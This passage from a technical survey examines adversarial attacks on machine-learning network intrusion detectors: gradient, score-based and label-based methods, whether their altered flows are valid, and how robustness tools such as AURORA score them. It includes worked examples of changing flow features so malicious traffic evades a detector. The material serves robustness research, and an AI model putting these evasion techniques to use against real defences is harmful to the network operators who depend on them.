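where Π takes a point that has left the permitted region and moves it to the nearest point inside. If the region is every point within ε of the original in each column, this is the same as BIM's clipping. The main difference is then that Mądry and colleagues started from random points in the region and ran the attack many times. For each of five test images they tried 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. On a table, a random start has a drawback, because it alters every column before the first gradient step, including columns that the detector ignores.

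The PGD formula does not require the permitted region to be a box around the original input. Mądry and colleagues define the region as the changes an attacker can make, and chose a box because it roughly captures which images look alike. Later versions for tabular data replace the box with rules about valid rows. When standard PGD produces an invalid row, the cause is therefore the region the experimenter chose rather than the use of gradients.

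### Changing fewer columns, or changing them less

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few columns as possible. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how each of the network's outputs F responds to each input column. For a target class t, such as "benign", the saliency of column i is

Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if increasing the column raises the target's output and lowers the other outputs combined, and zero otherwise. Reversing the two conditions ranks the columns that the attack should decrease. JSMA changes the most salient column by a fixed amount, recalculates the map, and continues until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

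In the example flow, the mean packet size has the largest weight. Lowering it by 0.1 takes the score from 0.24 to −0.06, so one change is enough. The altered row has 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and intact protocol columns. Its only error is the mean of 450, which should be 600.

DeepFool looks for the shortest straight-line path to the decision boundary. For a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, that path is

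r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖²) · w.

For a neural network, DeepFool treats the score as linear near the current point, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. In the example, s(x) is 0.24 and ‖w‖² is 16, so the mean moves by 0.045 and every other column by 0.015. The total distance is 0.06, compared with 0.28 for FGSM. But every column moves, so the packet count becomes 9.625 and the TCP value becomes 0.985. DeepFool also stops almost at the boundary, so small repairs can reverse the label change. Restoring the three protocol columns raises the score to 0.045 and sets off the alarm.

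Carlini and Wagner presented their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they point out that FGSM's design favours speed over finding the smallest change. Their own attack turns the search into one minimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · g(x + δ).

Here δ is the change to the row, and g is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The first term penalises distance, the second penalises failure to get that label, and the attack searches for a value of c that balances them. The main version minimises L2 distance. Another minimises L0 by running the L2 attack repeatedly, each time holding fixed the column that contributed least, until changing the remaining columns no longer produces the label. A third targets L-infinity.

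### Why moving every column breaks more rules

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute FGSM's effectiveness to the combined effect of many small changes, but each column that an attack changes is another chance to break a rule and produce an invalid value.

One-hot columns make the validity problem much worse. In NSL-KDD, one-hot encoding expands 41 features to about 120 columns, most of which come from three categorical features (protocol, service and connection flag). Switching to a different category takes two coordinated changes of size 1, so a step of 0.1 can't reach another valid value. In an image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the next valid value is 1/255 away.

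Changing fewer columns does not always make the output more likely to be valid. Minimising the number of changed columns favours changing one linked column and leaving the others as they were, as JSMA did in the example. Attacks that do this also tend to make larger changes, which can push a value out of its range.

### How many examples break the rules

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020) counted these violations on NSL-KDD in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*. An extended version from 2022 added UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, a 2017 dataset of flows from a simulated network. Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), reprints the extended version.

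The extended study trained a network with two hidden layers on each dataset and attacked the malicious test rows with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner versions. It used no clipping, to compare the attacks' full effects. It counted how many examples had a value outside the range found in the test data, a binary column with a value other than 0 or 1, or more than one active category for the same feature. Merzouk and colleagues also described a fourth criterion, broken semantic relations such as SSH over UDP, but did not count these because that would have required a full list of the rules.

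The results on NSL-KDD were:

| Attack | Mean number of columns changed | Out of range | Non-binary value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 121.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 120.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 121.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 13.9 | 99.38% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 17.0 | 73.70% | 75.46% | 28.26% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 3.7 | 70.27% | 58.01% | 0.24% |
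| JSMA | 2.3 | 0.01% | 31.93% | 31.02% |

The three attacks that changed nearly every column broke all three rules in every example, on all three datasets. Some of the values were impossible. FGSM produced a connection lasting −22 seconds, and DeepFool produced one that transferred −200 MB. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack set a packet's time-to-live field, whose maximum is 255, to 474.

For the attacks that move few columns, the share of invalid examples depended heavily on which columns the detector relied on. JSMA gave non-binary values in 68.32% of examples on UNSW-NB15, where it often altered the protocol, but in only 0.67% on CIDDS-001. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack almost never produced out-of-range values on CIDDS-001, but 99.74% of its examples there had a non-binary value. The shares also differed between the two versions of the study. On NSL-KDD, JSMA gave non-binary values in 67.29%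 of examples in the 2020 paper and 31.93% in the extended one. The exact figures for these attacks are therefore less reliable than the 100% figures for FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which appeared in both versions.

The out-of-range column in the table probably overstates the problem. Clipping would have easily removed these values, and a value above the test data's maximum may be unusual without being impossible. Clipping would not have repaired a TCP value of 0.9, so the other two columns are stronger evidence. An example that passes all three checks may still be invalid, because the criteria are necessary but not sufficient, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge.

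In the same study, FGSM reduced detection from 74.20% to 25.80% on NSL-KDD and from 88.01% to 11.99% on UNSW-NB15. BIM and JSMA ended at almost exactly the same rates, and Merzouk and colleagues knew of no clear explanation. But on each dataset the rates before and after the attack add up to 100%, as they would if the attacks reversed every label, so that rows the network had caught now evaded it and rows it had missed now raised an alarm. If so, the 25.80% still detected on NSL-KDD consists of rows that had evaded the network before they were altered. A real attacker would have left those rows alone, so their detection doesn't show that the network resisted the attack.

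Merzouk went back to FGSM and BIM in later experiments on detectors trained by reinforcement learning. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) criticises one of these studies for again modifying all features without applying the constraints.

### What remains after filtering

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much of a detector's apparent vulnerability disappears once invalid examples are removed. They altered only the malicious rows of NSL-KDD. Their main target was a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units. They ran FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores.

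Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack. Removing them reduced "severity" by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. The paper does not define severity, but seems to use it for the percentage of examples that fool a classifier.

Grini and colleagues then generated examples against three more complex networks. On a convolutional network, FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool left no valid examples at all, so the 80.3% maximum presumably refers to the simpler network. They also took the examples made on the simpler network and tried them on seven other classifiers. Four of these show the range of results, with severity in per cent before and after filtering:

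| Classifier | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Random Forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |

PGD looked the strongest of the three attacks before filtering, but was never ahead of the others afterwards. Anyone who ranked the attacks by unfiltered results would therefore have picked the wrong one as the main threat.

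The table shows only one increase after filtering, for JSMA against the nearest-neighbours classifier. Discarding examples can't increase the share of all attempts that succeed, so either the percentages after filtering cover only the remaining examples, or the filter changed some rows as well as removing others. The paper concludes that restricting examples to valid ranges often amplifies their impact, but this is the only increase among the 42 combinations of classifier and attack it reports.

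### Problems with the filter

The published filter covers only TCP. It keeps a row if the TCP column equals 1 and the row has at least one service and one connection flag that are allowed with TCP. It has no branch for UDP or ICMP, so it would reject even the unaltered attacks over those protocols in NSL-KDD. Grini and colleagues do not report how many of the original malicious rows pass the filter, so it isn't clear how much of the 80.3% is due to the attack algorithms.

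The filter also checks very few numerical relations. The paper discusses duration, byte counts and packet counts as sources of constraints, but the published algorithm tests only the binary and categorical columns, so a row with a negative duration could pass. A row with two active services could also pass, because the algorithm requires only that at least one of them is allowed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats obeying explicit rules as one of three separate tests, and Grini and colleagues' filter covers only part of that test.

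A smaller detail, how the filter converts values to integers, may matter more than either of these. The filter converts a row's binary and protocol columns before checking the row. The paper's text describes rounding to the nearest integer, but the algorithm casts the values to integers, which in Python and many other languages drops the fraction. The FGSM version of the example flow has a TCP value of 0.9. Rounding turns this back into 1, so the row passes the protocol test despite its 7.5 packets, whereas dropping the fraction turns it into 0, so the filter discards the row.

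If the code does drop fractions, an FGSM example can pass only if the gradient pushed the TCP column up or left it unchanged. This could also explain the result on the convolutional network, if that network's gradient pushed the column down. Grini and colleagues suggest instead that more complex networks have decision boundaries that are harder to cross with valid changes.

Even a perfect filter would only discard invalid examples, without looking for valid ones nearby. Every attack above produced an invalid row for the example flow, so an experiment that filtered their outputs would have reported no valid adversarial examples for it. Yet cutting the flow to 4,300 bytes and leaving the packets and duration unchanged gives a mean of 430 and a score of −0.015, so that row is consistent and evades the detector. The four empty results on the convolutional network therefore don't show that it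 is safe from valid attacks.

The filter is thus too strict about protocols and too loose about numbers, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how many real attacks would succeed. But the study does give good evidence that the unfiltered success rates of FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool depend mostly on rows that fail even basic checks.

### Why JSMA and Carlini-Wagner can both come out best

Grini and colleagues call JSMA the most practical of their attacks, but found the fewest invalid examples for Carlini-Wagner. These findings are compatible because practicality here refers to how many features an attacker would have to control, not how many rows pass the filter. JSMA changes two or three columns, but the row fails if one of them is a protocol or service column. A Carlini-Wagner example may change a dozen columns slightly and still pass, since the filter ignores most numerical columns,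 but an attacker would have to produce all of those changes in real traffic. Neither result shows that an attacker could make the required changes, since even JSMA's few columns may be impossible to change without changing others.

The good result for Carlini-Wagner seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the L2 version gave almost no valid examples. Much of the difference arises because Merzouk and colleagues counted every non-binary value as a violation, while Grini and colleagues first converted such values to whole numbers and did not check numerical ranges. The one rule that both studies emphasise is that a flow can't belong to several categories at once, and the L2 attack also did well on it in the earlier study, with no violations on any dataset.

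A likely reason is the way the original attack keeps values within bounds. It expresses each value through a function that is almost flat at the ends of the permitted range, so a column that starts at the minimum barely changes. A UDP column at 0 would then stay at 0, and the attack would not activate a second protocol. If this explanation is right, the attack satisfies the category rule by accident, and a different implementation or scaling of the data could remove the advantage.

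## Attacks that need only scores or labels

Gradient attacks can't run directly on tree ensembles such as Random Forest and XGBoost, so researchers test those models with attacks that submit inputs and look only at what the model returns. ZOO uses the model's scores, while the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only its labels. All three come from image research, and their outputs break many of the same rules on tables. (Whether a deployed intrusion detector would return anything to an attacker is a separate question.)

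### Estimating a gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to work without the model's internals. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means minimising a function using only its values and not its derivatives. The attack still minimises distance plus a penalty for failing to change the label, but it computes the penalty from the model's confidence scores:

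f(x) = max{log p(x) − log q(x), −κ}.

Here p is the model's confidence in the true label, q is its highest confidence in any other label, and κ is a margin of zero or more beyond which the attack gains nothing. If a two-class detector's confidence in "malicious" falls from 0.93 to 0.88, f falls from about 2.59 to 1.99. Chen and colleagues use logarithms because a well-trained model's confidence is often almost entirely in one class, and that class's score would otherwise dominate the others.

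The attack then estimates the slope of f in each column i by moving that column slightly up and slightly down:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

The vector eᵢ is 1 in column i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. For the linear detector from the FGSM example, raising the scaled example flow's mean packet size from 0.4 to 0.4001 changes the score from 0.24 to 0.2403, and lowering it to 0.3999 changes the score to 0.2397. Dividing the difference between the two new scores, 0.0006, by 0.0002 gives an estimate of 3, which is exactly that column's weight.

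ZOO needs two queries to estimate the gradient for each input value. For an image with 268,203 values, one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO picks values at random and updates one, or a small batch, at a time. Tables need far fewer queries. A full gradient over the roughly 120 columns of encoded NSL-KDD would take about 240.

### Why the estimate is zero on a tree ensemble

Suppose a detector is a single decision tree that raises an alarm when the mean packet size is 450 bytes or more. The example flow has a mean of 600. With the scaling used above, h corresponds to 0.15 bytes, so ZOO queries the detector at means of 600.15 and 599.85. Both are above 450, so they get the same score and the estimated slope is zero. The estimate therefore gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the column's value.

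An ensemble has many more thresholds, but the problem remains. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*). An input falls into one box per tree, and the ensemble's output is constant wherever those boxes overlap. ZOO gets a nonzero estimate only if a threshold lies within h of the current value, and then the estimate is far too large. A jump of 0.05 in f would give an estimated slope of 250.

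ZOO fails here because of its step size, not because the scores lack information. If h were 0.11 in the scaled column, ZOO would compare means of 765 and 435 and detect the threshold. But an attacker doesn't know in advance which step size suits which column. A zero result for ZOO against a tree ensemble is therefore very weak evidence that the ensemble is robust.

### Starting from the wrong side

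The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reverses the usual order of the search. It starts with an input that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and gradually moves it closer to the original. For images, the starting point can be random noise. To evade an intrusion detector, it could be any flow that the detector labels benign.

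Let o be the original and õ the current misclassified point, at distance d(o, õ). Each step has two parts:

1. The attack draws a random change of size δ·d(o, õ) and adjusts it so that the new point is as far from o as before. This moves the point sideways.
2. If the model still gets the new point wrong, the attack moves it towards o, reducing the distance by a fraction ε.

The attack keeps the new point if it is still misclassified and otherwise returns to the old one. It also adjusts its step sizes. If about half the sideways moves are still misclassified, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. If far fewer are, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

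The Boundary Attack requires no scores, but it takes many model calls. It used about 1.2 million calls per image against ResNet-50, an image classifier, before it stopped improving. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 calls and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool needed 7 calls and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer calls are enough if the attacker only wants a change too small to see.

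### Recovering a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every move that ends on the wrong side of the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, realised that these failures carry information too. HopSkipJump repeats three operations:

1. It runs a binary search between the original and a misclassified point to find where the label changes.
2. It tests many small random changes around that place and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct label.
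3. It takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified.

The next binary search, from the new point back towards the original, usually meets the boundary closer to the original than before.

The estimated direction at a boundary point x is

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu)·u,

where the sum runs over B random directions u of length 1, δ is small, and φ is +1 if the model gets the altered point wrong and −1 if it gets it right. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average value of φ, which reduces the noise when the point is not exactly on the boundary.

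The single-tree detector shows why this works without a gradient. Each test starts from a point at the 450-byte threshold and is written as a pair, with the change in mean packet size first and the change in duration second. The tests (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) lower the mean and return "benign", so they enter the average unchanged. The tests (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) raise the mean and return "malicious", so they enter with their signs reversed. The average is (−0.7, −0.1), which points almost entirely towards smaller packets.

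HopSkipJump uses 100√t queries in round t, so ten rounds take about 2,250 queries and forty take about 17,000, plus a few more for the binary searches. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with a ResNet classifier, the median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27.

### Why label searches work on trees

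A tree model's label carries less information than its score, and both stay constant under small changes to most inputs. Label-based attacks succeed on trees because they search for where the output changes, instead of measuring how much it changes near the original input.

Suppose the search starts with the example flow, whose mean is 600 bytes, and a benign row whose mean is 300. It tries 450 and gets an alarm, then 375 and gets "benign", then 412.5, and so on. After ten queries it has located the 450-byte threshold to within 0.3 bytes. ZOO could not detect any threshold between the two rows, but a binary search can find one given a single point on each side.

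Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, state this idea as a formula. For a direction θ from the original x, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

The classifier f jumps between labels, but g is usually continuous, because turning the direction slightly usually moves the crossing point only slightly. An attack can therefore estimate the slope of g by finite differences, a method that fails on f. Each value of g takes a binary search, so the attack needs many queries. Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, within 30,000 queries.

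HopSkipJump has also been effective against a Random Forest. Its developers converted every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to the forest, which removed any remaining smoothness. With a conversion threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial images were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, it took 25,000 queries to reach 99% at the same distance. At that threshold, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

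These searches can still miss much smaller changes. A tree ensemble's boundary has flat faces that meet at corners, so a search that moves along it may have to go around a corner, away from the original input, before getting closer. Zhang and colleagues note that label-based attacks tend to get stuck at these corners. On gradient-boosted trees trained on handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's largest change to any pixel was 8.36 times the smallest that would have worked. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which reads the trees' thresholds and changes one leaf at a time, reduced this ratio to 2.07. An experiment that allows only small changes could therefore count a HopSkipJump attempt as a failure even though a change within the limit would have worked.

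### Halfway between TCP and UDP

Binary search assumes that the points between two inputs are also valid inputs. This is reasonable for images, which can be blended, but not for network protocols. If the original flow uses TCP and the benign starting row uses UDP, the first midpoint has 0.5 in both protocol columns. This row is invalid, but the classifier will still label it, and the search will continue from that label.

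Numerical columns have a less obvious version of this problem. The midpoint between the example flow (10 packets, 6,000 bytes, mean 600) and a benign flow (20 packets, 2,000 bytes, mean 100) has 15 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 350, but 4,000 divided by 15 is about 267. Averaging preserves sums, so a total debt column would still equal the sum of its parts, but it generally doesn't preserve ratios, which are common in flow tables.

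Repairing the row after the search can undo the attack. Suppose the detector is a tree that raises an alarm when the TCP column is above 0.5, and the search ends with TCP at 0.4, UDP at 0.3 and ICMP at 0.3. The tree treats this row as "not TCP" and lets it pass. The usual repair sets the largest of the three values to 1 and the others to 0. This makes the row TCP again, so the tree raises an alarm.

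Invalid midpoints also affect the search. An attacker who can reach the detector only by sending traffic can't submit a query with half a protocol, or with 10.0025 packets as in ZOO's tests. Experiments that pass rows straight to the classifier don't have this restriction, so their query counts don't directly indicate how many connections an attacker would have to open.

### A boundary search for mixed tables

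*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the boundary search but restricts the values it can try. The attack ranks features by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to the model's output, and changes influential features more often. It changes numerical features at random, then brings them back within their permitted ranges. It switches a categorical feature directly to another valid category, usually one with a similar SHAP value.

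The attack widens these changes until the label flips, then runs a binary search between the last correctly labelled row and the first misclassified one. It then moves features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the label stays wrong. If a categorical feature would land between two categories, the attack snaps it to the nearest permitted one. It does this during the search, so it can respond if the snapping changes the label.

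Kazoom and colleagues tried to make eight models assign inputs to a chosen class, using five datasets. The models included XGBoost, CatBoost, a Random Forest and TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. Success rates ranged from 95.4% to 100%. None of the datasets contains network traffic. The closest to a security problem is credit card approval, where success rates ranged from 95.7% to 100%.

Some of the 100% results mean much less than they appear to. One dataset contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, and the task is to say whether one player has won. In another, the task is to say which way a balance tips, given the weights on it. Changing a square or a weight can change the correct answer, so a model that gives a new label after the attack may be right. The credit results are less affected because the label isn't an exact function of the columns, but a changed application can still deserve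 a different decision.

It is also unclear how many queries the attack needs. The paper describes it as query-efficient and reports an average of 3 to 10 iterations per example, with a maximum of 10. But the iteration count understates the number of queries, because the binary search and the final refinement both need labels repeatedly. Computing SHAP values usually takes many model evaluations as well.

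### A2PM: recorded ranges and combinations

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, used random changes instead of a boundary search. Their Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) first records which values occur in the data for each type of network attack. It then changes rows at random within the recorded values, gets the model's labels, and again changes any rows that the model still labels correctly. It stops when recent rounds have produced no new errors or when it reaches a limit. The attacker needs to know the features but not the model.

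A2PM makes two kinds of change. For numerical features, it records the minimum m and maximum M and computes

P = (M − m) · ε,

where ε is a random number, by default between 0.1 and 0.3. It adds or subtracts P and keeps the result inside the recorded range. If floods of junk traffic in the data have between 4 and 24 packets, and ε is 0.2, then P is 4 and a flow of 10 packets becomes one of 14 or 6. For categorical features, A2PM records which combinations occur together and replaces the whole combination with another. The user can lock some features, so that a TCP flow stays TCP and receives only connection states and flags that the data contains for TCP flows of the same attack type.

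This crude method suits tree ensembles because a change of 10% to 30% of a feature's range can cross many thresholds at once, whereas ZOO's tiny steps usually cross none. On two days of CIC-IDS2017, a neural network and a Random Forest both began with over 99% accuracy on attack flows. One round of A2PM targeting the "benign" label lowered accuracy by about 15% for the network and 33% for the forest, and after 50 rounds both models had very low accuracy. On IoT-23, a dataset of malware traffic from connected devices, the forest still had about 86% accuracy when the attack stopped making progress.

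Vitorino and colleagues require realistic examples to satisfy the rules of the network and fit the type of attack, because fooling the model doesn't guarantee that the cyber-attack succeeds (Vitorino, 2023, *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*). In their 2022 paper, they checked realism by examining one randomly chosen flow from each dataset. In the IoT flow, JSMA had activated both TCP and ICMP, while A2PM had switched to a combination of connection state and history found in other flows of the same attack.

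The other flow came from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. A2PM made the flow longer and slower, which fits the purpose of the attack, and the paper calls the result valid traffic. But the numbers contradict each other:

| | Duration (s) | Packets per second | Mean gap between packets (s) | Packets implied by the rate | Packets implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
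| Original | 109.0 | 0.0825 | 13.6 | 9 | 9 |
| After A2PM | 119.0 | 0.0429 | 19.4 | about 5 | about 7 |

A2PM changes each numerical feature separately, using a method that its developers describe as suitable for uncorrelated variables. It can therefore produce a flow whose duration, rate and gap between packets imply both 5 packets and 7, which is impossible. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), which ran A2PM for up to 15 rounds against each model, says that the recorded patterns take correlations between features into account. That is true for categories recorded together, but not for these three numerical features, which the attack changes independently.

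### AURORA's comparison

Silva, Maia, Vitorino and Praça compared these attacks in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, which introduces a testing tool called AURORA. Vitorino and Praça also developed A2PM. The target was a detector built with CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, and trained on GeNIS. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* describes GeNIS as a recent traffic dataset for small and medium-sized organisations.

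The detector used four features: the bytes sent by the source, the longest gap between the source's packets, the protocol and the connection state. It sorted flows into benign traffic and three attack classes with 99.74% accuracy. Silva and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test rows. The detector had labelled 263 of them benign and 737 malicious.

They ran ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in their original forms and again with constraints. The constrained versions rounded byte counts to whole numbers and kept only the largest value in each set of one-hot columns. A2PM ran once, with its own recorded patterns. (AURORA also includes Carlini-Wagner, but CatBoost provides no gradient for it.) The results were:

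| Attack | Any label change, unconstrained | Any label change, constrained | Malicious to benign, unconstrained | Malicious to benign, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 100% | 12.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 100% | 48.3% |
| A2PM | not applicable | 89.2% | not applicable | 84.5% |

The percentages for any label change are out of all 1,000 rows, and those for evasion are out of the 737 malicious rows. ZOO's reported distance from the original rows was zero, as expected if every slope it estimated was zero. A2PM was also the fastest, taking 0.17 seconds for the untargeted run, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump and seven for the Boundary Attack.

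The evasion rates are more relevant to security, as the constrained Boundary Attack shows. It changed 94 labels when it aimed for any error. The classifier labelled malicious traffic as benign in 59 cases, labelled it as a different attack in 21, and flagged benign traffic as malicious in 14.

The successes of the unconstrained attacks are largely impossible rows. A valid row has exactly one active value in the connection-state columns, but HopSkipJump's 1,000 rows had over 8,000. These columns also contained enormous values, which suggests that the attack used one range for all columns, as it would for pixels.

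The constrained figures probably understate what HopSkipJump could achieve with valid rows. The attack searches without constraints and stops close to the decision boundary, and AURORA repairs the row only afterwards. If the repair restores the correct label, the search doesn't resume. A2PM applies its rules in every round, so part of its lead over HopSkipJump comes from when the rules apply. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at each step in future versions.

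### Why worse attacks gave a better score

AURORA also combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. It discounts attacks whose outputs are far from the original rows, so that unrealistic examples don't make a model look weak. The distance is the straight-line distance over the scaled numerical columns plus the number of categorical columns that changed. Switching from one category to another changes two columns, so it adds 2 to the distance.

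The discount begins at a threshold:

T = 2C + Σ|median(Xⱼ)|,

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the median of each numerical one. Let e be the amount by which the distance exceeds T. The attack's success rate is then multiplied by

- 1, if the distance is within the threshold;
- 1 − 0.9e/T, if e is at most T;
- T / (20(e − T/2)), if e is larger.

For unconstrained HopSkipJump, the distance was 147.22 and the threshold was 4.03. This gives a multiplier of about 0.0014, which reduces the misclassification rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The constrained version stayed within its threshold, so its misclassification rate remained 42.9%.

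The final score is

100 − (A + M + D)/3,

where A is the discounted rate of reaching the target label, M is the discounted misclassification rate, and D is the percentage by which accuracy fell. The standard score averages over all attacks, and the worst case takes the most effective attack for each component. The same detector received very different scores:

| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst case |
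|---|---|---|
| Original ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump | 83 | 73 |
| Constrained versions plus A2PM | 65 | 13 |

On AURORA's scale, 83 is "very robust" and 13 is "not robust". The detector scores higher against the unsuitable attacks because the formula treats a discounted success as if the model had resisted, even though an invalid example isn't evidence that a model is either weak or strong. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and use the higher scores to show how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong attacks.

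The worst-case score of 73 depends on an inconsistency in the formula. AURORA discounts A and M but not D, because D mixes results on clean and altered data. In the worst case, the discount reduces A and M to almost zero, so nearly all of the 27 missing points come from D. If D had the same discount, the detector would score close to 100. With no discount, it would score about 12, almost the same as against the suitable attacks.

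ZOO also distorts the standard scores. Its zero success rates count as resistance, although it would probably fail against most tree ensembles, robust or not. Without ZOO, the standard score of 65 would fall to the low fifties.

The distance threshold is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Four of its 4.03 units come from the two categorical features, so an example can change both its protocol and its connection state without any discount. The distance reported for constrained HopSkipJump was 4.0, which suggests that its typical example changed both. Moving an attack from TCP to UDP may stop it from working, and the connection state depends partly on how the victim responds. A2PM's typical distance of about 2 suggests one changed category. A2PM kept the protocol locked in the 2022 experiments, but the configuration described for AURORA doesn't mention a lock.

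Some invalid rows can also keep their full weight. AURORA penalises fractional or multiple categories, but only in rows beyond the threshold. A row with TCP at 0.9 and UDP at 0.1 has two changed columns, the same number as a valid switch from TCP to UDP, so it could keep its full weight.

AURORA checks categories and whole numbers, and the paper leaves dependencies between features to future work. With only four features, few arithmetical contradictions can arise, so the test would not reveal the fault seen in the Slowloris flow. Silva and colleagues turned none of the altered rows into packets. A2PM's 84.5% is therefore the share of malicious rows it changed into rows labelled benign, and some of those rows may describe a different protocol or a connection that ended in a way the attacker can't control.

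## Searching only among valid rows

AURORA repairs a row only after the search ends. Most attacks designed for tables apply the rules during the search, when they can still influence it. How well these attacks work depends on the search method, where the rules come from, and how many of the real constraints the rules capture.

### Three kinds of constraint

Mutability constraints specify which columns the attacker may change, and usually exclude those that describe the server's replies. Value constraints limit what each column may contain. For instance, a packet count must be a whole number. Relational constraints limit which values can appear together in different columns, as when a service runs only over TCP.

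In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 38 handled the structure of values, 33 mutability and 28 relations, but only 13 handled all three. An attack that leaves out one of these constraints can still produce impossible rows, as A2PM did with the Slowloris flow.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, defined a small language for writing such rules. A rule compares two arithmetic expressions, or limits a column to a list of values, and "and" and "or" combine rules into longer ones. The expressions may include a column's original value, so a rule can require that the number of connections never fall below what it was before the attack. One of the rules for their credit data is the standard loan formula, which fixes the monthly instalment once the amount, interest rate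 and term are known. With Ω as the full set of rules, the altered row must stay within the perturbation budget and satisfy every rule:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω.

### Discard, repair or search inside

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid rows without looking for valid ones nearby, as Grini and colleagues did.

A second option is to repair the finished row with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of rules. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on 389 rows of botnet traffic from CTU-13, a dataset recorded at a Czech university. Plain PGD fooled their neural network on every row, but none of its outputs was valid. The solver made them all valid, but they no longer fooled the network. It was set up to find a valid row close to PGD's output, with no requirement to keep the wrong label. On the credit data, it found a valid row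 within the budget for only 2.43% of the loans, and again none fooled the network.

The remaining option is to apply the rules during the search. An attack can keep the row valid after every step, or it can pass through invalid rows as long as it ends on a valid one. Staying valid throughout can trap the search. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary experiments in which the valid rows around an input sometimes formed "archipelagos", small regions that an attack could not leave without breaking a rule. The invalid rows between TCP and UDP form such a barrier.

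### Moving linked columns together

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) keeps the row valid at every step by grouping dependent columns into families and changing each family as a unit. The attack first picks the changeable column with the largest gradient. If that column belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative, a member the user chose in advance, and recalculates the others. If the new row is too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the row is within the allowed distance. If the column has no family, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step.

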